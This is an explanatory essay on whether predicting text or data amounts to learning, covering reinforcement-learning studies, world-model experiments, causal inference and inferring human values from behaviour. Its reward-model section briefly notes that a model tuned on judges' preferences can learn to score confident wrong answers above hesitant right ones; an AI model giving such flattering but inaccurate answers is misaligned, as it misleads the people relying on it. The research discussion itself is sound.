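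In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that a system that imitates people can't correct their errors. A system trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got past each of these stages by making hypotheses and running experiments. Rewards from human judges have the same limitation, because a system can't discover a better strategy if the judges don't recognise it as better. Silver and Sutton want rewards based on measured consequences, such as exam results for a tutoring system or the strength of a new material.

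The objection is partly overstated. In training, next-token prediction does have a right answer, which is the token that came next. Besides opinions, text includes laboratory results, weather reports and the output of computer programs, and a model has to predict what happened to predict these well. But the objection is right that none of these data are about the consequences of the model's own actions, and the website with two headlines has the same problem.

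Patel's main reply was that text prediction gives a learner a good starting point. A system that already gets some answers right will sometimes earn a reward, and trial and error can improve it from there. Sutton granted that a system could in principle start with human knowledge and then learn from experience. He was doubtful because, in his view, researchers who began with human knowledge in the past became attached to it, and methods that scaled better overtook them. In a follow-up episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel compared human text to fossil fuels, which are not renewable but were not a dead end for civilisation.

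In a 2026 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton stressed a different point, that a language model's weights never change while people use it. He had by then founded a company to build systems that keep learning. The interviewers answered that models can learn from what is in their input. Lee and colleagues' experiment partly supports the interviewers, because the model learned from its own trials with every weight fixed. But it could do so only for problems like those in its training, and Sutton holds that the world is far too large for any training set to cover.

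The two sides disagree less about prediction itself than they appear to. Sutton considers prediction one of the basic ways animals learn, and he and Silver want agents to build models that predict the effects of their actions and to use those models to plan. He rejects predicting people's behavior as a substitute for predicting the consequences of actions.

A predictor can replace many of the trials when there are good data on the consequences of actions. *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over*, a 2024 essay in The New Atlantis, describes how researchers at Princeton trained a network on experimental data to predict when the plasma in a fusion reactor would become unstable. They then used the network's predictions to score a controller as it trained by reinforcement learning. The controller could practise without risk to the reactor, but the network had learned from experiments people had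 already run. If the controller moves into conditions those experiments didn't cover, it is learning from the network's guesses, which may be wrong.

### Does reward training add abilities to a language model?

If Patel is right, reinforcement learning should take a language model beyond what it learned from text. Developers now routinely train models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics with a known result or code with tests. This training raises accuracy, but it may do so either by adding new abilities or by making the model use its existing ones more reliably.

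*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure called pass@*k* to test whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it more reliable at what it could already do. The model gets *k* attempts at each problem, and the problem counts as solved if any attempt is right. The choice of *k* can change which model scores higher. Suppose a base model solves one problem 10 per cent of the time and another 5 per cent of the time, and training raises its success rate on the first to 90 per cent but lowers its rate on the second to zero. With one attempt at each problem, the average score rises from 7.5 to 45 per cent. With 128 attempts at each, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model solves only one.

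Yue and colleagues found this pattern in several families of models, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't explain the result, because when the researchers read the base model's solutions to the hardest school-level problems it had solved, they found at least one solution with correct reasoning for 24 of the 25 problems. By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's written solutions did extend the range of problems it could solve.

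This fits the account of reward tuning as updating, in which the reward multiplies the probabilities that the base model already gives. But a language model gives every string of tokens some probability, so whether an answer is "already there" is a matter of degree. An answer that the base model produces once in ten billion attempts is absent for practical purposes. Training that raised its frequency to once in a hundred would bring it within reach, which for a user would amount to a new ability.

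Pass@*k* also gives the base model some help, because a person or program has to pick the right answer out of the 128, and the base model can't always do that on its own. Sampling many answers and keeping the ones that pass a check is a form of trial and error, so the comparison is between doing the trials during training and doing them each time somebody asks a question.

### What prediction supplies

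Whether trial and error can begin depends on the probability that a base model gives to good answers, which researchers call *coverage*. If a solution takes ten steps and the model finds the right step one time in ten, it completes a solution about once in ten billion attempts, and the reward is zero until then. If the model finds the right step half the time, it completes a solution about once in a thousand attempts.

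Wang proves one version of this benefit. If a model predicts tokens accurately, most of its probability falls on the plausible ones, so later reward training has to choose only among those. A term in the bound on lost reward then shrinks from the logarithm of the vocabulary's size to the logarithm of the number of plausible tokens. If ten tokens in a vocabulary of 50,000 are plausible, the term falls from 10.8 to 2.3. Even a modest reduction at each token matters in a long answer, because blind search would have to get every token right.

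This is good support for Patel's reply. It also suggests that reward training should stall when the remaining problems lie outside the coverage. In standard training, a model learns nothing from problems it never solves, since they give no reward. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that training on a suitable sequence of problems can take a model past the limit of its base model. Each stage makes some solutions likely enough that the model can find harder ones in the next stage and be rewarded for them.

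### The newest results

The 2026 studies disagree, in large part because their training differed in length and purpose. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before reward training and right after it. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. Short training had mainly taught the model to lay out its answers properly. But another 2,000 steps of training, after progress seemed to have stopped, raised accuracy from 30 to 41 per cent, which the paper takes as evidence of a modest but real gain in reasoning.

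*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of such training, found no expansion in the set of problems the model could solve. With 64 attempts per problem, the base model solved 20 of 30 problems and the trained model solved 19, none of them among the ten the base model had failed. The team cancelled a longer run because of this result. The decision seems a reasonable use of a budget, but the result seems weak evidence about longer runs, especially since the team did not test ProRL, a recipe the paper mentions. ProRL trains for more steps on more varied tasks. It also periodically resets the reference model that the trained model is penalized for moving away from, which lets the trained model move further from where it started.

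Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, argue that the answer depends on the task. They gave a model a search tool and trained copies of it on the same 200 questions, one by reinforcement learning and one by imitating worked solutions. The questions needed either two separate searches or two searches of which the second depended on the result of the first, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. The table gives the number of test problems, out of 100 of each kind, that each model solved at least once in 64 attempts:

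| Test problems | Base model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, without the tool | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two separate searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Two dependent searches | 77 | 73 | 81 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning extends what an agent can do when it must gather information in sequence, but their numbers are small for such a conclusion. On dependent searches, the trained model solved five problems that the base model had missed and missed one that the base model had solved. If training had no effect and each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22 per cent of the time. On mathematics, which neither form of training covered, three problems changed in each direction.

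The comparison with imitation is firmer. The copy of the model trained by reinforcement learning solved nine dependent-search problems that the copy trained by imitation missed, and missed only one that the imitation copy solved. A split that uneven would occur by chance about 2 per cent of the time. Both copies trained on the same questions, so here the model learned more from its own attempts than from predicting someone else's solutions. However, there were only 200 of those solutions, and the researchers had assembled them from annotations. They also found that reinforcement learning mostly shifted the model towards strategies it already had, and that the gains came from better use of what it retrieved.

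These studies suggest that short reward training mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. Longer or better-staged training can probably go further, because it can raise the probability of a solution in steps, but the measured gains beyond the base models are still modest. None of the experiments was as large as the leading laboratories' training runs.

### The proofs of 2026

Mathematics is a good test because a new proof can't be in the training data. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). The result shows that such systems can do more than repeat recorded answers, but we can't tell from the proof how much text prediction and reward training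 each contributed.

More is public about AlphaProof, an earlier Google DeepMind system that Silver and Sutton use as their leading example. They report that it began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more through reinforcement learning with a program that checks proofs. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof learned through both prediction and trial and error, but trial and error produced nearly all the data.

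Sutton doesn't think success in mathematics answers his objection. The rules of a proof checker are known exactly, so a system can work out the consequences of a step without learning them, as it can in chess. In the physical world, it has to learn them first. A computer can also check a hundred million attempted proofs, but nobody can run a hundred million clinical trials. The proofs are therefore strong evidence that a system can go beyond its human data where checking is easy and reliable, but much weaker evidence about medicine or engineering.

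### Prediction as trial and error

Barto and Dietterich pointed out that turning a prediction task into a reinforcement learning task is easier than the reverse. For text, the action is to name the next token, and the reward depends on whether it was right. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel called imitation "just short horizon RL", with episodes one token long. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) uses this framing to train a model on ordinary text. The model writes out its reasoning about what comes next and gets a reward if its prediction matches the real token.

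The choice of reward changes what the model learns. Suppose the next token is "tea" with a probability of 60 per cent and "coffee" with 40 per cent. If a correct guess earns 1 point, a model that always guesses "tea" averages 0.6 points, while one that guesses in the true proportions averages 0.52. This reward therefore favours never guessing "coffee", and the model loses the probabilities that a doctor or a bank would need. Rewarding the logarithm of the probability it gave the actual token would preserve them, but that is the same as using log loss. A wrong guess also provides less information than log loss does, because it rules out only one token of perhaps 50,000, while log loss uses the correct token.

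In exchange, the reward version lets the model learn the steps that most text leaves out. The model can try different lines of reasoning and strengthen those that end in the right token, so trial and error improves its predictions. It can strengthen only the reasoning it tries, so coverage matters here too.

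## Does accurate prediction amount to knowing how something works?

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, argued in a 2023 interview with Patel that accurate prediction does amount to knowing how something works. He said that a model can be really good at next-token prediction only if it understands "the underlying reality" behind the text. People's words come from their thoughts, feelings and ideas, so in his view a good enough predictor could deduce all of these. In another conversation that year, he gave the example of a model predicting the murderer's name on the last page of a detective novel, just before the detective reveals it. A model that could do this for any detective novel would have to follow the plot and the clues.

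A reader can also do fairly well by always naming the least suspicious character. As with the geometry proof, missing this one word barely lowers a model's average score. Even a perfect predictor may not know what produced its data, because different mechanisms can produce the same data.

*When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) gives the example of an object circling a fixed centre. Under one law, the pull towards the centre weakens with the square of the distance, like gravity. Under another, it grows in proportion to the distance, like the pull of a spring. In suitable units, both pulls equal 1 at a distance of 1, so an object circling at that distance moves at a speed of 1 under either law. Even a flawless recording of this orbit, however long, wouldn't let us determine which law applies.

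A different experiment can distinguish the two laws. If we release the object from rest at a distance of 2, its initial acceleration is 1/4 under the first law and 2 under the second. After 0.4 units of time, the predicted positions are about 0.138 apart. With an instrument whose typical error is 0.1, one release leaves a 25 per cent chance of picking the wrong law, and averaging ten releases cuts this to about 1.5 per cent. Yuan and Liu prove that, under some technical conditions, a learner can recover the law to any accuracy if and only if, for every pair of candidate laws, some permitted experiment can tell the two apart. Their budget counts only the resources used by experiments, so more computation cannot replace a missing experiment.

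### Kidney stones

In medicine, acting on accurate predictions can mean choosing the worse treatment. C. R. Charig and colleagues reported in 1986 how often two treatments for kidney stones succeeded:

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 93% (81 of 87) | 87% (234 of 270) |
| Large stones | 73% (192 of 263) | 69% (55 of 80) |
| All patients | 78% (273 of 350) | 83% (289 of 350) |

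B succeeded more often overall, yet A did better on both small and large stones. This happened because doctors used A for most of the large stones, which are harder to treat by either method.

If we know only that the next patient received B, 83 per cent is the right prediction. That is a statement about *observing* B, and part of what it reflects is that patients who get B tend to have small stones. A hospital choosing a treatment needs to know what would happen if it *intervened* and gave everyone the same one. About 51 per cent of the patients had small stones, so if stone size is the only thing that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome, the success rate for A would be

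0.51 × 0.93 + 0.49 × 0.73 = 0.83

The same calculation for B gives 0.78, so the two percentages change places.

The predictor would have favoured A if its data had included the size of each stone, but adding information doesn't always help. Suppose another hospital had the same numbers, but its table recorded low or high inflammation on the day after treatment instead of stone size, and the hospital had assigned treatments by coin toss. B would then work largely by reducing inflammation, which was low in 77 per cent of the patients who got B and 25 per cent of those who got A. Comparing only patients with equal inflammation would hide this benefit, and the hospital should give everyone B. A predictor would learn the same probabilities from either table, even though the right advice would be different for each hospital.

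### The causal hierarchy

Judea Pearl, who developed much of the modern theory of causation, sorts questions into three levels: what we observe, what happens if we intervene, and what would have happened if things had gone differently. Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved that for nearly every causal system, there is another that gives the same probabilities for all observations but different answers about some intervention. Similarly, for nearly every system, there is another that gives the same answers about all interventions but different answers about what would have happened in some case.

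A hypothetical drug trial shows the gap between the second and third levels. Half the patients who take the drug recover, and so do half of those who don't. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure everyone who would have stayed ill without it and keep everyone else ill. Unless something measurable distinguishes the two kinds of patient, both explanations predict the same result for every future trial. No obtainable data could then show whether the drug helped a particular patient, so a predictor could never be scored on that question.

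The theorem still allows causal conclusions from ordinary records if we add assumptions. We got an answer from the kidney data by assuming that stone size was the only common cause. Sometimes the data come from interventions. If a coin flip decides who gets which treatment, knowing that a patient got B tells us nothing about what the patient was like beforehand, so an ordinary prediction of the outcome is also a prediction of the treatment's effect.

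### Interventions written as predictions

Finnian Lattimore and David Rohde argued in 2019 that causal questions need no special calculus, because Bayes' rule can answer them. Their method puts recorded and future patients into one probabilistic model. For the kidney data, the model would assume that both groups have the same mix of stone sizes and the same chance of success for each combination of size and treatment. It would not assume that treatments are chosen in the same way, because the hospital sets the treatment for future patients. The predicted success rate for future patients is then 83 per cent with treatment A and 78 per cent with treatment B.

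This turns the causal question into a prediction about unseen data, as the hypothesis requires. The causal assumptions still lie in the choice of which parts the two groups share. For the inflammation table, we would instead assume that each treatment has the same effect on inflammation in both groups, and the same model would favour B. Similarly, a predictor that acts avoids self-delusion by leaving the usual reasons for an action out of the calculation when it chose the action itself.

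Somebody has to supply the assumptions, but they can go into the training data instead of a formula. TabPFN learned to fill in tables by training on artificial ones, and in 2025 two groups used the same approach to predict the effects of interventions. Jake Robertson and colleagues trained one such network, Do-PFN, using a program that generates random causal systems. For each system, the program draws a table of ordinary records and works out what happens when somebody sets the treatment from outside. The network learns to predict the outcomes of the intervention from the ordinary records. On artificial test cases, it estimated effects accurately without being told which variables caused which.

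The causal hierarchy theorem applies to this network too. If two kinds of causal system explain a table equally well, the best the network can do is average their answers, weighted by how common each kind was in training. Suppose the network is given the kidney stone table without labels, and the training program made stone-size and inflammation systems equally often. It should then predict a success rate of about 81 per cent for A and 80 for B, which gives little reason to prefer one treatment. If stone-size systems had been nine times as common, it should predict 83 and 78. The choice of treatment would therefore depend on a setting in the program that made the artificial tables.

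CausalPFN, by Vahid Balazadeh and colleagues, relies on a more familiar assumption, that the table has a column for every common cause of the treatment and the outcome. On average, it outperformed established methods on three standard groups of benchmarks, which are partly simulated because researchers rarely know the true effect of a treatment on real patients. The assumption is common in medical statistics, but researchers can't confirm it from the table. Given the kidney records without the stone sizes, a model of this kind would estimate that B is better.

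These networks are good evidence that a model can perform causal inference by making predictions, but their causal knowledge comes from whoever decided which causal systems to simulate.

### An Othello board inside a network

In other cases the data do determine the mechanism, at least in principle, and we can ask whether a trained predictor contains it. The first well-known experiment used Othello, a board game in which two players place discs on 64 squares and turn over each other's discs. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small GPT-style model on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input was only the names of the squares played, such as E3, without the board or the rules. About one in 10,000 of its top predictions was an illegal move.

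Li and colleagues then trained a *probe*, a small separate network, to tell from the model's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong on 1.7 per cent of squares, compared with about 26 per cent for an untrained model. They also altered the internal activity so that the probe would read one disc as the other colour. The model's predictions changed to match the legal moves on the altered board, with an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the alteration.

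The second result is stronger evidence, because a probe could pick up information that the model never uses. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that a much simpler probe, a weighted sum, also works if it classifies each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. So next-token training can produce an internal representation of the board that the model uses.

### A map of Manhattan

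Predicting legal moves is a weak test of whether a model has learned to represent a game's board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a simplified Connect 4, in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full and any column with space is a legal move. If the grid has 1,000 rows, a model that ignores the game and picks a column at random names a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions. The paper also proves that a model which is right about *every* legal next move has recovered the rules completely, but one that is nearly always right may have recovered none of them.

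Their alternative compares longer continuations. The model should allow the same continuations after any two sequences of moves that lead to the same position. If the positions differ, it should allow some continuation after one sequence that it rejects after the other. In Connect 4, the difference may appear only when a column fills up, hundreds of moves later.

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to models trained on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The models nearly always gave a legal turn and usually found the shortest route, and probes appeared to find the taxi's current location in their internal states. But they did poorly on the tests. When the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by a model's directions, it contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. Detours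 also made the models less accurate. Vafa told MIT's news office that closing 1 per cent of the streets cut accuracy from nearly 100 per cent to 67 per cent.

Zhong and colleagues found a similar weakness inside models trained on small street networks. Their next-token model solved about 97 per cent of its route-finding problems. Yet when two journeys had the same goal and the same next position, the model's internal states had an average similarity of only 0.22, where 1 means they point in the same direction. With their correction for multi-token prediction, the figure rose to 0.38.

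The training data probably explain part of the difference between the map results and the board results. Vafa and colleagues also tested two Othello models. The one trained on random play passed, while the one trained on championship games failed, although both nearly always named legal moves. Champions avoid bad moves, so many positions never appear in their games. Similarly, a record of sensible taxi journeys contains little about what to do after a wrong turn.

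### A predictor of orbits

Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force that also accounts for falling objects and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model trained to predict orbits would also learn Newton's law of gravitation. They simulated ten million solar systems with up to ten planets each and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions were very accurate. One step ahead, its mean squared error was about 1/6,000 of the error from assuming that the planet doesn't move.

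The researchers then trained the model on a small amount of additional data to output the force on each planet. Someone who knows Newton's law needs only a few examples to see what the task is. The model predicted the forces in our solar system poorly. On a larger set of systems, the researchers searched for the formula that best described its answers and got a different one for each of five samples. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*)), where *m* is a mass. The same search found Newton's law all five times when applied to the answers of a simple method that was given the true positions, speeds and masses.

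Such a search probably returns odd formulas when there is no clean pattern to find, so they are better evidence that the model lacked Newton's law than that it had five other laws. Another objection is that a planet's mass hardly affects its path around a much heavier star, so a model can predict the path well without tracking the mass, although the force depends on it. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by including two known forces from each test system in the extra training. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, and the result was no better.

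Three chat models of the time, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were given a smaller version of the test. Each received 450 positions and 10 force values, without being told that the values were forces, and had to fill in the remaining values. Most of the answers were poor, even though all three models had certainly been trained on text about Newton's law. These models are now well behind the best, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

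Vafa and colleagues also ran a version of the test on Othello. They gave every board a random label of 0 or 1, trained each model on 100 labelled examples, and checked whether it treated two move sequences alike when they led to the same board. Earlier training on Othello games made no difference to the transformer's score on this check (0.70 with it, 0.71 without), and it made the transformer worse at telling different boards apart. The transformer was especially likely to confuse boards with the same legal moves. When a model had to reconstruct the whole board, it often got some discs wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged.

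That is understandable, because a transformer is trained to predict moves and can look back at the whole game each time, so it never has to carry a complete board from one move to the next. Its partial knowledge was still useful. When the new task was to say which colour had more discs, the transformer trained on Othello games was right 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for one that started from scratch.

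### Was Newton's law there after all?

Two replies from 2026 dispute what the orbit experiment found. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that the extra training destroyed the knowledge it was meant to reveal. They repeated the experiment without changing the trained model, and estimated the force from a weighted sum of its internal activity. On 50 test sets with conditions outside the training range, these estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.05 when the whole model was given extra training, as in the original test. Every star in the extra training data had the same mass, and the model's internal record of speed and distance became weaker after that training.

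The opposite error also occurred. Several models had failed to learn to predict a simulated supernova, and probes of the unchanged models recovered almost no information about its energy. Extra training still produced a correlation of 0.71, because the model learned the answer during the test.

This is a fair criticism of the method, but it doesn't fully answer Vafa and colleagues. The readings were off by about 25 per cent on average, and reading a force from a model doesn't show that the model uses that force to predict. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether the model would use Newton's law in a new task, and it didn't.

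Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the design of the model. The original version divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated every interval as a separate token. At the start of training, the model had no information about which intervals were close together, and it never fully learned their spatial arrangement. It therefore lacked accurate distances and could hardly work out a force that depends on them.

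Liu and colleagues gave their models ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training so that the models learned to recover from small errors. They then varied how many past positions a model could see. The table gives how well a weighted sum of the model's internal activity matched each quantity, where 1 is a perfect match:

| Quantity | Model sees 2 positions | Model sees 100 positions |
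|---|---|---|
| Force on the planet | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Shape of the ellipse | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With only two positions, a model can't fit an ellipse reliably. It can estimate the planet's velocity from them, and then needs the acceleration to work out the next position. For a short time step Δ*t*,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δ*t*²

A model that sees 100 positions can fit the ellipse and continue the curve, as Kepler would have done. This model also predicted better than the one that saw fewer positions, because fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to noise. Picking the model with the lower prediction error would therefore have meant picking the one with the less accurate internal record of the force.

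Liu and colleagues had to know that Newton's law uses only the recent past before they could design a model that found it. The orbits they used were also simpler than the original ones, with a single planet and the same central pull every time. On such data, Kepler's ellipses and Newton's force give the same predictions, so accuracy can't distinguish between them. The predictions would differ if a rocket pushed the planet or a second star passed by. We would then expect the model that fits ellipses to fail, although Liu and colleagues only speculate that it would.

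So Sutskever's claim seems right in a limited sense. A good predictor has to capture whatever makes a difference to its predictions, and the Othello experiments show that this can include a good deal of hidden structure. But that structure only has to be good enough for the model's training data, and an explanation is mostly valuable for cases outside those data.

### Agents that must contain a model

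*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent which can reach many different goals must have learned to predict its environment, whatever its design and training. Here a *world model* is an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given situation leads to a given next situation.

The proof recovers these probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose pressing a lever opens a door half the time, and we want to learn this from the agent without touching the lever. We ask it to press the lever 100 times and make the door open either at most *k* times or more than *k* times. The agent has to show with its first action which result it is aiming for. When *k* is 20, a competent agent aims for more than 20, and when *k* is 80, it aims for at most 80. Its choice switches when *k* is near 50, so we can infer that the probability is about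 a half.

If the agent's chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible, for goals with up to *n* stages, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

When *P* is a half and δ is 10 per cent, the error is at most 25 percentage points for goals of 10 stages and 7.5 points for goals of 100. An agent that often fails can still reveal an accurate model if its goals are long enough. But agents that care only about the next step need to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is, and Richens and colleagues prove that these agents' choices reveal nothing definite about the probabilities.

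The theorem assumes that there are finitely many situations, that the agent can get from any one to any other, that the probabilities never change, and that the agent sees everything relevant. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that don't see everything relevant. The original theorem also requires the agent to be competent at every goal in a certain set, and real agents rarely are. In an experiment with 20 situations and 5 actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, but the average error of the recovered model still shrank at about the predicted rate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

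This is good evidence that learning to act involves learning to predict, even when nobody trains the agent to predict. It shows that the agent's choices contain the information in its model, but not that the agent uses the model when it plans. It also doesn't show that training on prediction alone would produce such an agent.

The model that the theorem guarantees may also fall short of causal knowledge. Richens and colleagues point out that if two features of the environment change together at each step, an agent can reach all its goals without knowing which feature affects the other. It would need that knowledge if somebody altered one of the features directly. Richens and Tom Everitt had proved in 2024 that an agent which copes with enough changes of this kind must have learned a causal model. Adapting to a changed environment therefore takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a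 familiar one.

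## Can human values be learned by predicting human behaviour?

Records of human behaviour contain only what people did and said. People's wants have to be inferred from these records, and very different wants can lead to the same behaviour. This is a difficulty for some supporters of the hypothesis, who argue that if any learning task can be framed as prediction, a model trained to minimise its error on such records could learn everything that people want.

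### Inferring a goal from behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward from somebody's policy, which is the reverse of finding a policy that earns a given reward, as reinforcement learning does. A record of a woman's drive to work doesn't show what to do when the bridge is closed, but a system that has inferred she was trying to reach the office can find another route.

Most methods assume that people choose well apart from random slips. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer can infer without that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which gives the value of each option, and a planner *p*, which turns those values into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The observer sees only the resulting policy, π = *p*(*R*).

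Suppose Sam takes the cake whenever a waiter offers cake or fruit. At least three accounts fit:

| Value of cake | Value of fruit | How Sam chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Takes the better option |
| −1 | 0 | Takes the worse option |
| 0 | 0 | Takes cake out of habit |

Each account gives "cake" a probability of 1 every time, so each has a log loss of zero. But a waiter who wants to please Sam should bring cake if the first account is true and hide it if the second is. If the third is true, the choice makes no difference.

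A different experiment can separate two laws of force that predict the same orbit, but no experiment on Sam's choices can separate these accounts, because they can make the same predictions about every situation, including those nobody has tried. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer can already predict a person's behaviour perfectly in every situation, and prove that *any* reward function is compatible with that behaviour. The proof takes one line, since there is always a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward function is. They also apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever an assistant does, its loss is at least half the largest possible loss under some reward function that fits the behaviour.

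### Why a preference for simplicity doesn't help

Solomonoff's predictor copes with having too many hypotheses by favouring short programs, so we might hope that the sensible account of a person is also the shortest. The main result of Armstrong and Mindermann is that a preference for simplicity doesn't remove the ambiguity. They argue as follows:

1. Running a planner on a reward function produces the person's behaviour. A program for the pair therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone.
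2. The habit account consists of the program for the behaviour, an instruction to ignore the reward, and a reward of zero. It is therefore almost as short as any account can be.
3. Reversing both the values and the way the person uses them leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds very little length. Every sensible account therefore has an opposite that is about as simple.

Suppose the shortest program for somebody's behaviour is a million bits long, the habit account adds 50 bits and the sensible account adds 1,000. Under Solomonoff's weighting, the habit account would then count 2^950 times as much as the sensible account.

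The proof assumes a programming language in which these small changes take little code. It also doesn't show that the sensible account is longer than the habit account. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for that only informally. A sensible account has to specify how far each choice departs from what the person wants, and human biases are intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are mistakes. The informal argument seems plausible, but the reversal in step 3 is a serious problem even without it.

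### Assumptions about mistakes

One reply is to assume something about how people make mistakes. A common assumption, called *noisy rationality*, is that people choose better options more often than worse ones and make serious mistakes less often than small ones. This rules out the possibility that Sam hates cake but always picks it.

However, a method that assumes noisy rationality misreads people whose mistakes are systematic. If Sam is on a diet but gives in whenever cake is on the table, the method will infer that Sam wants cake, and more examples will strengthen that inference. Researchers have built methods that allow for specific biases, such as overvaluing immediate pleasure, and infer the bias and the preferences together. Armstrong and Mindermann don't object to these methods, but they argue that the assumptions behind them, which they call *normative*, can't come from the observations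 alone. People make similar assumptions whenever they judge what somebody else wants. As with causal questions, once somebody has supplied the assumptions, a predictor can do the rest.

Another reply is to examine the person's internal reasoning. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with a very strong hand that loses only if Bob holds two particular cards. Bob is betting confidently, and Alice stays in. She may want his money and think he is unlikely to hold those cards, or she may want to flatter him by losing and take his confidence as a sign that he holds them. We could tell which from the steps of her reasoning, but only if we knew which process in her brain represents "my chance of winning".

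Even with the right assumptions about people's mistakes, their behaviour may not fully determine their values. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what several kinds of data leave undetermined, even in unlimited amounts. If Sam always ranks cake above fruit and fruit above nothing, and never makes a mistake, we learn the order of Sam's preferences but not their strength. The order is enough to decide which dessert to serve Sam, but not to choose between guaranteed fruit and a coin toss for cake or nothing, because that choice depends on whether fruit is worth more than half as much as cake to Sam.

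People behave erratically, but Skalse and colleagues show that the right kind of randomness helps in learning their values from their behaviour. If someone makes more mistakes when two options are close in value, the frequency of the mistakes reveals how far apart the options are. This works only if the assumed pattern of mistakes is correct.

Inferred values can also fail in a new environment. Suppose a machine gives out cake or fruit with equal probability, and Sam's use of it shows that a turn is worth 3 points to him on average. Cake might be worth 4 and fruit 2, or cake 0 and fruit 6. Both possibilities fit everything Sam does with this machine. If the owner refills it with only cake, a turn is worth 4 points in the first case and 0 in the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward inferred only from demonstrations can be wrong by any amount wherever actions have different consequences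 from before. Asking Sam to compare a turn that gave cake with one that gave fruit would show which of the two possibilities is correct.

### Asking people what they prefer

Developers of language models collect comparisons of this kind. They show people two answers to the same question, record which one each person prefers, and train a *reward model* to predict the choice. The reward model gives each answer a score *r*, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns two scores into a probability:

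P(A preferred to B) = exp(*r*(A)) / (exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability that a person prefers A is 73 per cent. The log loss is 0.45 bits if the person chooses A and 1.89 bits if they choose B. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same result. Developers then use the scores as the reward when they tune the language model.

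So a reward model is a predictor in the strict sense. In one of their most favourable results, Skalse and colleagues show that if people really choose according to this formula, unlimited comparisons between all possible stretches of behaviour determine the reward of everything that can happen.

Real judges don't follow the formula exactly. If 73 per cent of them prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, an accurate reward model scores the wrong answer one point higher, and the log loss does not penalise this. The formula also treats disagreement as noise. The 73 per cent could mean that everybody slightly prefers A, or that 73 per cent strongly prefer A and the rest strongly prefer B. The model gives the same scores in both cases, although the fair decision might differ.

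People also say what they want, and models trained on text have many such statements in their training data. Sam, for example, may have written, "I wish I could stop eating cake." Using these statements is probably the best practical way to deal with the ambiguity. But making a statement is also behaviour, so inferring what someone wants from it requires an assumption about how often people mean what they say.

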